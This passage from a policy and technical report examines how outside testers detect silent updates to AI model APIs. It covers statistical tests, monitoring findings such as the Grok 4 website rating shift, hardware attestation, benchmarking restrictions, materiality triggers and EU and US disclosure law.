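Suppose "yes" and "no" have equal scores, so each has a probability of 50%, and an update then raises the score for "yes" by 0.05. The probability of "yes" rises only to 51.2% at a temperature of 1, but to 99.3% at a temperature of 0.01, where an outsider needs only a few answers to notice that "no" has almost disappeared.

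Exact ties are common, though they should be extremely rare, probably because computers round the scores and the calculations vary slightly between requests. To find ties, B3IT sends many short inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. This worked on roughly three quarters of the 131 endpoints searched.

| Method | What the tester compares | Cost of hourly tests for a year, at GPT-4.1 prices | Main limitation |
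|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Average log probabilities of one token | $0.14 | Most endpoints don't return log probabilities |
| B3IT | First tokens of answers to border inputs | About $2.20 | The tester may have to find new border inputs after each change |
| Model Equality Testing | Whole answers, token by token | $146 | Weak against small changes |
| Stability Monitor | Short answers converted to vectors | No published figure (800 requests per fingerprint) | Small changes can take many fingerprints to detect |

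### Repeated tests and false alarms

A 5% limit is reasonable for a single test, but monitoring involves many tests. If the tester ran the refusal test daily for 30 days and nothing changed, they would expect 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 false alarms on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 79%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the limit by the number of tests. For 30 tests, each p-value must fall below 0.05/30, or about 0.0017, which requires a z of about 3.1. The rise from 4% to 7% would no longer count as a change. The rate would have to reach 9%, or the tester would have to ask about 1,140 questions per period instead of 500. Gao and colleagues applied this correction when they combined results from three kinds of prompt.

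Hourly monitoring makes the problem much worse. With 8,760 tests a year at the 5% level, a single unchanged endpoint would raise about 438 false alarms. Chauvin and colleagues therefore dropped the p-value for live monitoring and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This rule probably excludes nearly all random fluctuations, but also many small real changes.

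Stability Monitor instead accumulates evidence with e-values, which work like a bet. A gambler starts with $1 and repeatedly bets, at odds that are fair if the system hasn't changed, that it has. If it hasn't, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches $20 is at most 5%, however long the betting goes on. The monitor can therefore check every few hours without a growing risk of a false alarm, but small changes take longer to detect. In controlled trials with hourly fingerprints, the monitor detected a new model, a new version, new serving software and quantization at the next fingerprint. It needed 18 fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

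B3IT can also raise false alarms, because it takes only three new answers per border input. If two tokens are equally likely, all three answers will be the same a quarter of the time, which looks as if the other token had disappeared. The live version averages over five inputs and counts a change only if it lasts at least four days, so it would not report a change that a provider reversed after two days.

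### What monitoring has found

Chauvin and colleagues suspected 37 changes over more than four months of monitoring 189 endpoints at ten providers, or about 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. The suspected changes affected 29 endpoints at seven providers. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2 per endpoint per year, and OpenAI's 19 endpoints had no suspected changes.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable because their published weights do not change. But the sample leaned heavily towards companies that host open models, since OpenAI, xAI and Azure accounted for only about a fifth of the endpoints. The providers the team contacted did not confirm any of the changes, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

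The B3IT team checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog. On 29 January 2026, the company began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Chauvin's blog post *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* describes this as happening "silently (though with a public announcement)". It was not a silent update in the sense used here, because the public changelog named the model and gave the date. After any alarm, a tester should therefore search the provider's changelog before calling the change silent.

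Stability Monitor found large differences between companies that served the same open model, Kimi-K2. In November 2025, nearly every fingerprint of DeepInfra's version registered as a change, while the endpoint of Moonshot, the model's developer, showed no changes. In December the monitor flagged a change at another host, Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. Such confirmations are rare, and this one shows that the method can detect a real event.

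Other audits compare an endpoint with a trusted reference. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints that served Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and on one task its version of Llama-3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 did. Together AI's endpoints passed every test. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded that company. Gao and colleagues state that no audited company saw the results before publication.

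Similar tests target resellers, which pass requests on to other companies' models and could secretly substitute cheaper ones. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, use questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where it often repeats the same wrong answer. They found that 7 of 28 endpoints were inconsistent with the models they claimed to serve. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask the model to make simple choices, such as picking a random number from a list, because models differ in which options they pick most often. Their audit takes 250 requests and costs between $0.003 and $0.048.

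These results are not counts of silent updates, because a host that failed may have served the same altered model since launch. An honest reseller could also fail if the developer updated the model after the auditor recorded the reference answers.

### Grok 4 on the website and through the API

Most of this monitoring uses APIs, but many people use AI models through a website or app. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina, 2026) tested both, and in one case only the website changed.

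They asked several models to rate the scientific reliability of a statement from 0 to 100. The statement dressed up an ethnonationalist argument against migration as evolutionary biology. xAI's Grok 4 gave these ratings:

| Period | Website, mean rating | Website, standard deviation | API, mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October to 3 November 2025 | 33.2 | 30.6 | 24.8 |
| 8 to 11 November 2025 | 71.0 | 2.0 | 24.8 |

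On the website, the first set of ratings ranged from 10 to 92 and the second only from 70 to 75. Ratings of two control statements stayed near 100 for the well-established one and near 0 for the long-refuted one, so the model had not simply begun to rate everything higher.

The evidence for a change is good, although the first two rounds were exploratory and used few runs and only one disputed statement. The narrower spread of ratings is stronger evidence than the higher average, because the early average came from widely scattered ratings.

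The cause is less certain. On 7 November, Elon Musk reposted a message citing sources inside xAI about an update to Grok's system prompts. But the website may instead have switched to another model. Later that month, a faster version called Grok 4 Fast gave a rating of 70 in all 20 API runs, close to what the website had begun to return. Either explanation would fit the unchanged API results. Scarso and colleagues found no official documentation and say they do not know what happened.

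The website and the API later diverged again. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast's ratings averaged about 72 on the website and 75 through the API. By February 2026, the website gave a rating of 0 in 13 of 15 runs, while the API average was still 75. Someone who monitored only the API would have missed both changes.

### What a detected change leaves unknown

A black-box test rarely shows which part of the system changed. Miao and colleagues say that their test alone cannot distinguish a substituted model from added retrieval, tool use or other changes in the serving software.

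Further comparisons can narrow down the cause. If the website's answers change and the API's do not, as with Grok 4, new weights behind the API probably didn't cause the change. If one host's version of an open model changes while the others stay the same, the host probably changed something. On one endpoint run by the host Chutes, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, so Chauvin and colleagues suspected a superficial change to the tokenizer.

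Detecting a change also does not show whether it affects users. A method that can detect one step of training on one example will flag changes that almost nobody would notice. Gao and colleagues compared their distance measure with accuracy on programming tasks and found only a moderate relationship (R² = 0.39). Some pairs of endpoints gave very different answers but had similar accuracy, often because both did badly in different ways.

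A test can also miss an important change. If a new filter blocks only questions about doses, a monitor that sends the letter "x" every hour will not detect it. Finding a classifier's rare triggers requires prompts written for that purpose. Tests that check only the first token can miss a change that shortens answers without changing their opening words.

A test also does not show whether a change was deliberate. Parasail's failed machine triggered the same kind of alarm that an intentional switch to cheaper hardware could have.

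### Providers that want to avoid detection

These tests work best when nobody is trying to defeat them. A provider could recognise the test prompts and send them to the original model while everyone else gets a cheaper one, or it could split all requests between the two at random. Cai and colleagues found that when only 20% of answers came from a quantized copy, Gao and colleagues' test detected it about as often as it would raise a false alarm. Fang and colleagues report that their own method detects a substitute model 95% of the time when it handles 15% of requests, but this figure comes from simulations.

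Ordinary service rules can also hinder monitoring. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter, which made one-token monitoring there more expensive. OpenAI's own API still allowed one-token requests, and there is no evidence that the rule was aimed at monitors.

Deliberate evasion is a bigger concern with a dishonest reseller than with a provider that forgot to publish a notice, because the provider has no reason to build a system that hides the change.

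### Hardware attestation

Statistical tests estimate whether two systems behave alike. Hardware attestation could show directly which program is running, but only if the provider cooperates. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that even the machine's operator cannot read or alter.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes the main steps. When the provider loads software into the sealed area, the hardware calculates a hash of it, called a measurement. It then signs a report containing the measurement, and the customer can trace the signature back to the chip's manufacturer. The customer supplies a fresh random number for the report, so the provider cannot reuse an old report. The report also includes the encryption key for the connection, which ties the report to the current session. Finally, the customer compares the measurement with a published value.

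A provider could include the model's weights in the measurement and publish the resulting hash in its system card. A customer who receives a report with the same hash would then know that the service is running the model the provider tested. The hash does not reveal the weights, so the method could also work for closed models.

The slowdown from this protection seems manageable. Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without it. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected version produced 943 tokens per second instead of 971, about 3% fewer. With a single request, it produced about 15% fewer. Much larger models spread over many chips might behave differently. Cryptographic proofs would remove the need to trust the hardware, but Chauvin and colleagues report that one system takes several minutes to produce a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model.

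Attestation has limits even where a provider offers it:

- It identifies the software but does not show that the software is safe or honest. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* points out that a measurement is only informative if it corresponds to source code that someone has audited and that others can compile into exactly the same program.
- The customer must trust the chip's manufacturer and its signing system, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes. Attackers can also sometimes extract secrets from the sealed area through physical measurements or flaws in the processor.
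- A report about a machine does not automatically prove that a particular answer came from it. *AEX* describes this link as only indirect unless the provider's software adds it.

For silent updates, the most important limit is how much of the system the measurement covers. If it covers only the model, the provider can still change the safety classifier, system prompt or router without changing the measurement. A pinned snapshot has the same gap. To close it, the provider would have to measure every part that shapes the answer. Each small repair would then produce a new measurement, and customers would still need a notice to learn what the repair was for.

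### Contract terms that restrict testing

Customers may also need permission to test. Abraham and Bucknall read nine developers' terms of service and found that six had restrictions that could apply to benchmarking (systematic testing of a model).

Among the developers, only Cohere mentions benchmarking in its terms, which ban use of the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products, which Abraham and Bucknall think could plausibly extend to benchmarking. The study found no such restriction at Meta, DeepSeek or AI21. Together AI, an inference host, also prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

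The figure of six therefore combines one explicit ban with five clauses open to interpretation. A university that counts refusals is not obviously building a competing product, but a researcher who depends on API access may not want to risk losing it over a disputed clause. The risk has some basis, at least for competitors, since Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access under a clause of this kind in July 2025. News reports at the time listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns.

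Companies with good documentation do not always allow outsiders to check it. Cohere had the highest percentage score for disclosure in the study, just ahead of OpenAI, but its terms contain the most explicit restriction on checking.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe harbour, a legal rule that would protect people who test AI systems in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. They point to similar protections in copyright law, financial regulation and whistleblower law.

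How useful a safe harbour would be for finding silent updates would depend on its terms. If testers had to notify the provider before testing, the provider could recognise their requests and treat them differently, so it would be better to notify the provider afterwards. A strict ban on commercial purposes would exclude companies that sell monitoring, even though hourly tests over several years need steady funding. A safe harbour would protect testers from being sued or cut off, but it would not oblige providers to return log probabilities or accept one-token requests.

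## Deciding whether a change is material

A black-box test can show that a system's answers changed, but someone still has to judge whether the change affects users enough to warrant disclosure. An average over all prompts is a poor way to judge this.

### Why an average misleads

Suppose 1% of the prompts sent to a chatbot concern medicine doses, and a new safety classifier raises the refusal rate for those prompts from 10% to 60%. Nothing else changes. The overall refusal rate rises by

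0.01 × (0.60 − 0.10) = 0.005

or half a percentage point. If the chatbot refuses 4% of all other prompts, the overall rate goes from 4.06% to 4.56%. The provider could truthfully call this a slight increase. But a nurse who used to get an answer to nine dose questions in ten now gets an answer to four. If the chatbot receives 10 million prompts a day, it refuses 50,000 more of them.

An average can also hide two changes that cancel out. Suppose another 1% of prompts ask for help with dangerous chemicals, and the same update lowers the refusal rate for those from 90% to 40%. The overall refusal rate then stays the same, even though the chatbot now refuses more questions from nurses and gives more help to people who want to poison someone.

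The choice of prompts therefore matters more than their number. A tester sampling everyday prompts would need about 26,000 in each period for an 80% chance of detecting the half-point rise, while twenty questions about doses in each period would usually be enough.

Accuracy has the same problem. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, notes that retraining a model on new data can make it worse for the group it already serves worst. He adds that a comparison between a doctor and an AI system can come out differently for the whole population, a local community or patients with one disease, and that there may be no obvious reason to prefer one over the others. The same applies to comparing two versions of one system.

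An update can be material even if it improves the model. Hatherley cites research by Gagan Bansal and colleagues in which people working with an AI system did much worse just after an update, because they had learned when to trust the old version. Their results recovered as they got used to the new one. A test based only on whether the model got worse would miss this temporary drop.

Breaking the results down by subject helps, but the size of the measured change depends on how the subjects are chosen. If dose questions make up a tenth of all health questions, a 50-point rise in refusals for doses appears as a 5-point rise for health. It makes sense to look for the largest change in any subject where people rely on the answers and act on them. A change that affects few prompts can matter a great deal if a wrong answer or a refusal could injure someone.

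### Three triggers and their duties

Abraham and Bucknall object that existing rules use terms such as "material change" without specifying how much behaviour must change. They propose replacing them with three triggers, each with its own duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Benchmark scores shift beyond a threshold, refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety prompts, or a dangerous capability appears | Evaluate the model fully again, and possibly reconsider its legal classification |
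| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts shift beyond a threshold, for example in meaning or in how reliably they follow a required format | Update the documentation |
| Component | The provider modifies a system prompt, classifier, retrieval system, routing policy, tokenizer, tool access or the computation allowed per answer | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

Abraham and Bucknall call the numerical thresholds illustrative but propose no actual numbers. They also leave open which behaviours matter and how to calibrate the measurements, so nobody could yet use the capability or drift trigger to settle a disputed case. The component trigger needs no threshold, but it does need a reporting deadline, which they also leave open.

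The new dose classifier would set off the component trigger on the day the provider installed it. Whether it also set off the capability trigger would depend on how many of the safety prompts were about doses. If ten out of 1,000 were, the classifier would cause about five more refusals, and the averaging problem would return. If 200 were, it would cause about 100 more.

The proposal also does not guarantee that the public learns of a change. Under the EU's code of practice, the drift trigger leads to updated documentation, which goes mainly to the regulator and to companies that build on the model, so a provider could fully meet this duty and still update a model silently.

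### Should every component change count?

The component trigger has no materiality test, so a provider that rewrites its system prompt must log the change even if the measured answers stay the same.

The best argument for treating any change to a component as material is that the provider can no longer decide privately that a change is minor. An auditor with access to the provider's deployment records could check whether the component had changed without running any prompts.

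The provider may also not know what effect a change will have when it makes it, and the length of an edit to a system prompt is a poor guide. For example, changing "answer questions about doses" to "answer general questions about doses" adds one word but could stop the chatbot from giving any patient a specific dose.

The main argument against the component trigger is that it would produce too many notices, a problem Ferrario and Hatherley warn about. A provider that adjusted its routing policy ten times a day would produce 3,650 entries a year. The entry about dose questions would be easy to miss, and a hospital that repeated its tests after every entry would run them ten times a day.

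Some components also have no clear moment of change. A router may send more requests to a small model when the servers are busy, which changes the answers people get even though the router is working as designed. A search index takes in new pages all the time. Abraham and Bucknall list "routing policies" among the components, which suggests that only a new routing rule would count as a change, not heavier traffic under the existing rules. A regulator would have to spell this out for each component.

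A provider could handle the volume problem by logging every change but sending notices only about those above some threshold. If software can search the log, readers can ignore it until they need it. A researcher whose refusal counts jumped on 2 May, for example, could look up what changed that day. Ferrario and Hatherley suggest a similar division, with a short notice for people using the system, a summary for managers and a full record for auditors.

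The component trigger therefore works well as a record-keeping rule, but it cannot replace a judgement about materiality. Without that judgement, even an unlogged spelling correction would count as a silent update.

### Gaming and cost

Any measured threshold gives providers a reason to stay just below it. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge this as a Goodhart effect, in which a measure stops being useful once people aim for it. A provider could keep its model's answers to the reference prompts steady while the model's other answers changed.

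They suggest rotating the test prompts or letting qualified outsiders use prompts that the provider never sees, which they expect to reduce the problem but not eliminate it. But a new set of prompts can give a different refusal rate even if the system hasn't changed, so with rotation nobody can compare this year's result with last year's. The provider can avoid this problem by running the old and new versions on the same fresh prompts before it switches. Outsiders usually can't, because the old version is gone by the time they learn of the change.

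A provider could also divide a large change into small ones. If ten updates each raise refusals for dose questions by five points, none exceeds a ten-point threshold, but together they raise refusals from 10% to 60%. Comparing each version with a fixed starting point would prevent this.

Companies are most likely to object to the burden of thresholds. Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist because thresholds would add compliance work, expose them to audits and limit their freedom to make changes. They reply that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes, though they do not claim that AI carries the same risks.

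That comparison shows that such rules can exist, but not that they would be practical for a service that changes several times a week. A better reply is that only the capability trigger requires a full re-evaluation, and most changes would need no more than a log entry. Regulators could reduce the work further by approving routine changes in advance. Ferrario and Hatherley describe a plan for medical software in the United States in which the manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make and how it will keep the product safe and effective while making them.

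### Trustworthiness profiles

Ferrario and Hatherley propose a different way to decide which updates to disclose, intended mainly for AI in high-stakes work such as medicine. The provider first writes a trustworthiness profile, which is a list of properties the system should have and a method for measuring each one. The list might include accuracy, stability when the input data change, and how well human oversight works. At any time t, the measurements form a list of numbers:

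m(t) = (m₁(t), m₂(t), …, mₙ(t))

A rule then sorts this list into a few levels. In the simplest example, the profile contains only accuracy, and the boundaries are 0.68 and 0.9. A system whose accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.91 stays in the top level. If its accuracy falls below 0.9, the system drops a level, and the provider may have to correct it, restore the old version or have it assessed again. The levels are meant to stop small fluctuations from causing repeated reviews, although a system with an accuracy very close to 0.9 could still cross the boundary again and again.

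Many updates leave the system in the same level but still matter to users. For these, the provider discloses an update at time tᵢ if

Δ(m(t₀), m(tᵢ)) > ε

Here t₀ is the time of deployment, Δ measures the distance between the two lists of numbers, and ε is a threshold chosen for the setting. The simplest Δ adds up the absolute differences.

For the dose classifier, the distance is 0.005 if the profile contains only the overall refusal rate, and 0.005 + 0.5 = 0.505 if it also contains the refusal rate for dose questions. With ε set at 0.1, only the second profile leads to disclosure. The method therefore avoids the averaging problem only if whoever wrote the profile thought to include dose questions.

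Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate their proposal with an invented system that helps emergency doctors decide whether to treat a stroke patient on site, transfer the patient or wait. After eight months, new firmware on the hospitals' CT scanners changes the input data, and the provider retrains the model. Average performance improves slightly, but the system now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients, and borderline cases switch between treatment and transfer. Doctors who had learned what to expect from the old system could misjudge the new one. Ferrario and Hatherley would put a dated banner in the software, warning that recommendations for patients over 75 may differ and linking to a summary.

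The rule measures distance from the original deployment, so it catches a large change made in small steps but can miss a reversal. Suppose an update moves the system far from its starting point, users receive a notice and adapt, and a year later the provider restores the original behaviour. The distance from t₀ is then zero, so the rule requires no notice, even though every user would feel the change. Also measuring the distance from the last disclosed version would solve this.

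The proposal also holds providers accountable for choosing not to disclose an update. A provider that decides an update is below the threshold must document that decision, and reviewers can examine it if a patient is later harmed.

A profile would be much harder to write for a general chatbot than for a stroke system, which makes one kind of recommendation. People ask a chatbot about law, medicine, programming and their marriages. Ferrario and Hatherley accept that no single method can determine the right measurements and thresholds, and that providers must justify them case by case.

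### What providers' changelogs contain

*Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes research published by The Future Society, a non-profit, on 143 changelogs from Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI between October 2023 and January 2025. That figure gives some idea of how many updates a materiality test would have to sort. The researchers grouped the updates into eight types and compared each with the sources of systemic risk named in the EU's AI Act and code of practice.

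The researchers found that 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk, through new features, better capabilities or wider deployment. Only 4.8% focused on improving safety or security. Neither percentage matches a whole number of updates out of 143, so they must have used a different total or a weighting that the article does not explain.

The 61.1% is the share of updates that could raise risk, and the researchers did not measure whether any of them did. The category is broad, and the article's examples of changes that should lead to a comprehensive risk assessment include a longer maximum answer for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, web search in Mistral's chatbot and the launch of Google's Gemini app on iPhones. The researchers also found that updated models scored on average 10.2% higher than the original releases on graduate-level questions and 32.3% higher on mathematical reasoning. These gains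 are large enough that an evaluation of the original release describes the updated model poorly.

The article recommends standard public documentation for every model change, but a full risk assessment only for changes that add capabilities or features or bring the model to new platforms. It suggests that minor improvements could have a simplified assessment or none, and that regulators should encourage safety enhancements. This approach resembles combining a complete log with selective alerts.

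Treating safety enhancements favourably could cause problems, though. The provider of the dose classifier would probably call it a safety enhancement, and the article does not discuss whether a stricter filter could harm people who need the answers. A materiality test should be based on the size of the effect on users, whatever the provider's reason for the change.

The researchers worked from what the companies had published, so the study could not include silent updates. It also provides little evidence of how often providers change classifiers or routing without a changelog entry.

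### What the law requires

Laws in the EU, California and New York impose duties when a model changes, but most of them concern the model itself and have little to do with the software around it.

| Rule | Change that triggers a duty | Who must be told | Would a classifier or router change alone trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | One that makes the model's documentation out of date | AI Office on request, and companies that build on the model | Probably not, unless the documentation covers that part |
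| European Commission guidelines | Modifying another company's model with more than a third of its original training computation | The same recipients, because the modifier becomes a provider | No |
| EU code of practice | One that materially undermines the case for accepting the model's risks | AI Office | Yes, if that case relied on the classifier or router |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new intended purpose | Whoever carries out the new assessment | Yes, if it has that effect |
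| California, SB 53 | Deploying a new or "substantially modified" frontier model | The public | Probably not, unless the developer's own criteria include it |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same as in California | The public | The same as in California |

#### The European Union

The AI Act distinguishes between general-purpose models and the AI systems that companies build with them. According to Aspen Digital's summary of the law, providers of general-purpose models must keep their technical documentation up to date and give relevant documentation to companies that build on the model. Article 53 requires providers to give the technical documentation to the AI Office and national authorities on request. Providers must also publish a summary of the training data, but the Act doesn't require them to announce each change in the model's behaviour publicly.

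Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Their providers must evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. If a provider uses a safety classifier to reduce those risks, removing it could breach the duty. But the article sets no threshold of change above which a provider must re-evaluate a model or disclose that a classifier has changed.

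The Commission's guidelines contain the only numerical threshold, which the Commission calls indicative. A company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, that means more than about 3.3 × 10²⁵. Abraham and Bucknall point out that the threshold applies mainly to further training. Rewriting a system prompt uses no training computation, however much it changes the answers. The threshold determines which company has the duties of a provider, but not when the original provider should disclose its own updates.

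The code of practice is voluntary, but it comes closest to covering safeguards. Signatories with systemic-risk models give the AI Office a report explaining why they consider each model's risks acceptable, and they agree to update it if something materially undermines that explanation. If the report relied on a classifier that blocks questions about biological weapons, a provider would probably have to update the report after weakening the classifier. It would not have to do so after making the classifier stricter about medicine doses, because that change does not increase the risks the report covers. The full report goes to the AI Office and not to the public.

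The code also allows a lighter assessment for "safely derived models", such as a smaller model distilled from one the provider has already assessed. The article on the OECD's site proposes treating updates the same way when they neither add capabilities nor weaken safety features. The provider would still have to establish that an update meets both conditions.

The AI Act has a separate test for high-risk systems, such as those used in medical devices or hiring. Ferrario and Hatherley explain that a "substantial modification" is a change that affects compliance with the Act's requirements and was not planned for in the provider's original assessment, or one that alters the system's intended purpose. Such a change leads to a new assessment. The test covers the whole system, so a new classifier or router could meet it, as could a change to how people supervise the system. General chatbots usually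 fall outside the high-risk category.

#### California

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report includes the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results.

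The law requires frontier developers to report a substantial modification publicly no later than the change itself, but it does not define "substantially modified". Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to need a report. Each company therefore writes its own materiality test, though outsiders can read it and compare it with what the company does. Smaller frontier developers must publish the reports but not a framework, so they do not have to explain their test to anyone.

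A change to a classifier or router alone probably does not count as material. The law defines a frontier model by the computation used to train it, and it defines deployment as making the model available for uses that include "combination with other software". This wording implies that the surrounding software is separate from the model. The opposite reading is arguable, because the law's definition of an AI model begins with "an engineered or machine-based system", which could describe a model together with its filters. A developer could remove the doubt by including classifiers in its own criteria.

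Other duties could apply to a weakened classifier. If the developer promises a particular classifier in its safety framework, removing it could violate the duty to follow the framework. If the developer changes the framework first, it must publish the change if it is material. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. A company that removed a safeguard and kept advertising it might violate this ban, but silence about the removal is harder to treat as a false or misleading statement. None of these duties would cover the stricter filter for dose questions, because it is unrelated to catastrophic risk.

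Even a published report may not count as disclosure as defined here. SB 53 requires a release date but no snapshot identifier, so a developer could comply without telling users which API model the report describes.

An older California law has a broader trigger. According to the legislative digest in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), developers must publish documentation whenever they release a substantial modification to a generative AI "system or service". Those words could include a classifier or router. But the documentation concerns the system's training data, so a user would learn little from it about why the chatbot had stopped answering.

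#### New York

New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. The governor signed its current version on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. The bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), has the same trigger, computation threshold and public report as California's law, and it also leaves "substantially modified" undefined. New York requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the decision, while California requires them to describe only how they approach it. This gives New York's regulator slightly more reason to reject a vague answer.

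New York's law does not cover companies that only host other developers' models or build on them, according to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). California's definition of a frontier developer also requires the company to have trained a frontier model or started to. An inference host that reduced the precision of someone else's weights would therefore not have to report the change publicly in either state, even if its customers got noticeably worse answers.

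Both states also require developers to report critical safety incidents, which include deaths or injuries after a loss of control over a model. California allows 15 days and New York 72 hours. An investigation might trace such an incident to a changed safeguard, but both states exempt the reports from public records requests. The public would get only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

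## Checking for a public record with a version and a date

Once a tester has established that a system changed materially, they still have to search public documents to find out whether the provider disclosed the change. Suppose a chatbot began refusing questions about doses on 2 May. The tester finds the identifier of the model in use, then searches current and older copies of the provider's changelog for an entry that gives the affected version and the effective date. They then try to link that version to a published safety evaluation.

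An entry with a version and a date is enough to show that the update was not silent. The link to a safety evaluation also shows whether the published test results describe the version people now use.

### Finding the identifier

A program that uses an API sends a model name with every request, and some APIs return an identifier with the answer. Saving both is useful because a request for an alias may return the name of a dated snapshot. However, the provider supplies the returned name, so it only shows which version the provider claims to have served.

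The same model can have different names on different services. On Anthropic's API, one version of Claude Haiku is named claude-haiku-4-5-20251001. On Google Cloud it is claude-haiku-4-5@20251001, and under the naming format for Amazon's Bedrock service it is anthropic.claude-haiku-4-5-20251001-v1:0. Someone who searches a changelog for the wrong form may find nothing.

Amazon also offers a separate service, Claude Platform on AWS, which uses Anthropic's model IDs unchanged. AWS's *Available models* gives claude-opus-4-6, claude-sonnet-4-6 and claude-haiku-4-5 as examples, but the list doesn't show which IDs are fixed snapshots and which are aliases. Under Anthropic's published naming rules, the two 4.6 IDs are fixed snapshots, and claude-haiku-4-5 is an alias that can move to a newer snapshot.

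Some version labels do not refer to the model. In its release notes, Anthropic (2026) tells developers to send an "anthropic-version" header with every request. This header gives the version of the interface, so a company that logs only this value could not tell from its logs that the model had changed.

Chatbot users often see only a family name, such as "GPT-5". They can still narrow the search by noting the name on the screen, the date and time, and whether they used the website or the app.

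### Reading the changelog and its older copies

Providers often spread their notices over several pages. A chatbot may have release notes separate from the API changelog, and another page may list models due to be retired. If an inference host serves the model, the host's changelog matters too. In January 2026, for example, Together AI redirected requests for an older Mistral model to a newer one and posted the notice in its own changelog.

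An entry can also be incomplete. On 22 October 2024, Anthropic (2024) announced in its release notes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet "just got an upgrade". The entry has a date but doesn't identify the version, because the old and new models were both called "Claude 3.5 Sonnet". Anthropic put dates in its snapshot identifiers at the time, so a reader could look for a new identifier in the list of models. If another public page supplies the missing version, the update was not silent.

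A provider can edit a changelog at any time, so it is useful to check older versions of the page, and web archives keep dated copies of many pages. Suppose a copy from 3 May has no entry about the chatbot's filter, and a copy from 12 May has one dated 2 May. The provider must have posted the entry after the first copy was made, but a reader who saw only the current page would assume it had been there since 2 May.

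Archives can also show that a provider's general promises have changed. At the time of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic told developers that models with the same snapshot date were "identical across all platforms". Anthropic now warns in its documentation that the software around the weights can change. Both statements can be true if "models" meant only the weights, but a developer who read the older one could easily have thought it covered that software too.

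A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than it seems. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared how well its researchers and an AI agent could find information on 100 points for each of six companies in the companies' public documents. On average, the agent found additional information on 13 points per company, and the researchers found information on eight that the agent had missed. The agent also returned material that only looked relevant, so people had to check its results.

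These researchers were experienced and spent weeks on the work. A tester should therefore write "no notice found on these pages as of 20 May" and list the pages, since the provider may have published the notice elsewhere.

### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard gives some idea of how often such a search can succeed. It has 29 questions about each of nine companies that serve their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21.

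| Subject | Questions | What the scorecard asks |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | 4 | Whether names identify versions, whether users can pin one, where aliases point, and whether answers include a version identifier |
| Changelog | 5 | Whether one exists, whether it covers changes in behaviour and safety, whether software can read it, and whether developers receive notifications |
| Chatbot and API | 2 | Which API version the chatbot uses, and whether the changelog covers the chatbot |
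| Retirement of models | 6 | Whether there is a written policy, how much notice users get, and how long models last |
| Safety evaluations | 7 | Whether published results name an exact version, and whether the provider repeats the tests after an update |
| Reproducibility | 3 | Whether users can reduce randomness, and what information comes with each answer |
| Monitoring | 2 | Whether software can request a list of models, and whether the terms allow benchmarking |

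Four more questions cover the model version, technical details such as quantization, fixed identifiers for each deployment, and records of past deployments. They apply to seven inference hosts: Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI, Replicate, AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI and Google Vertex AI.

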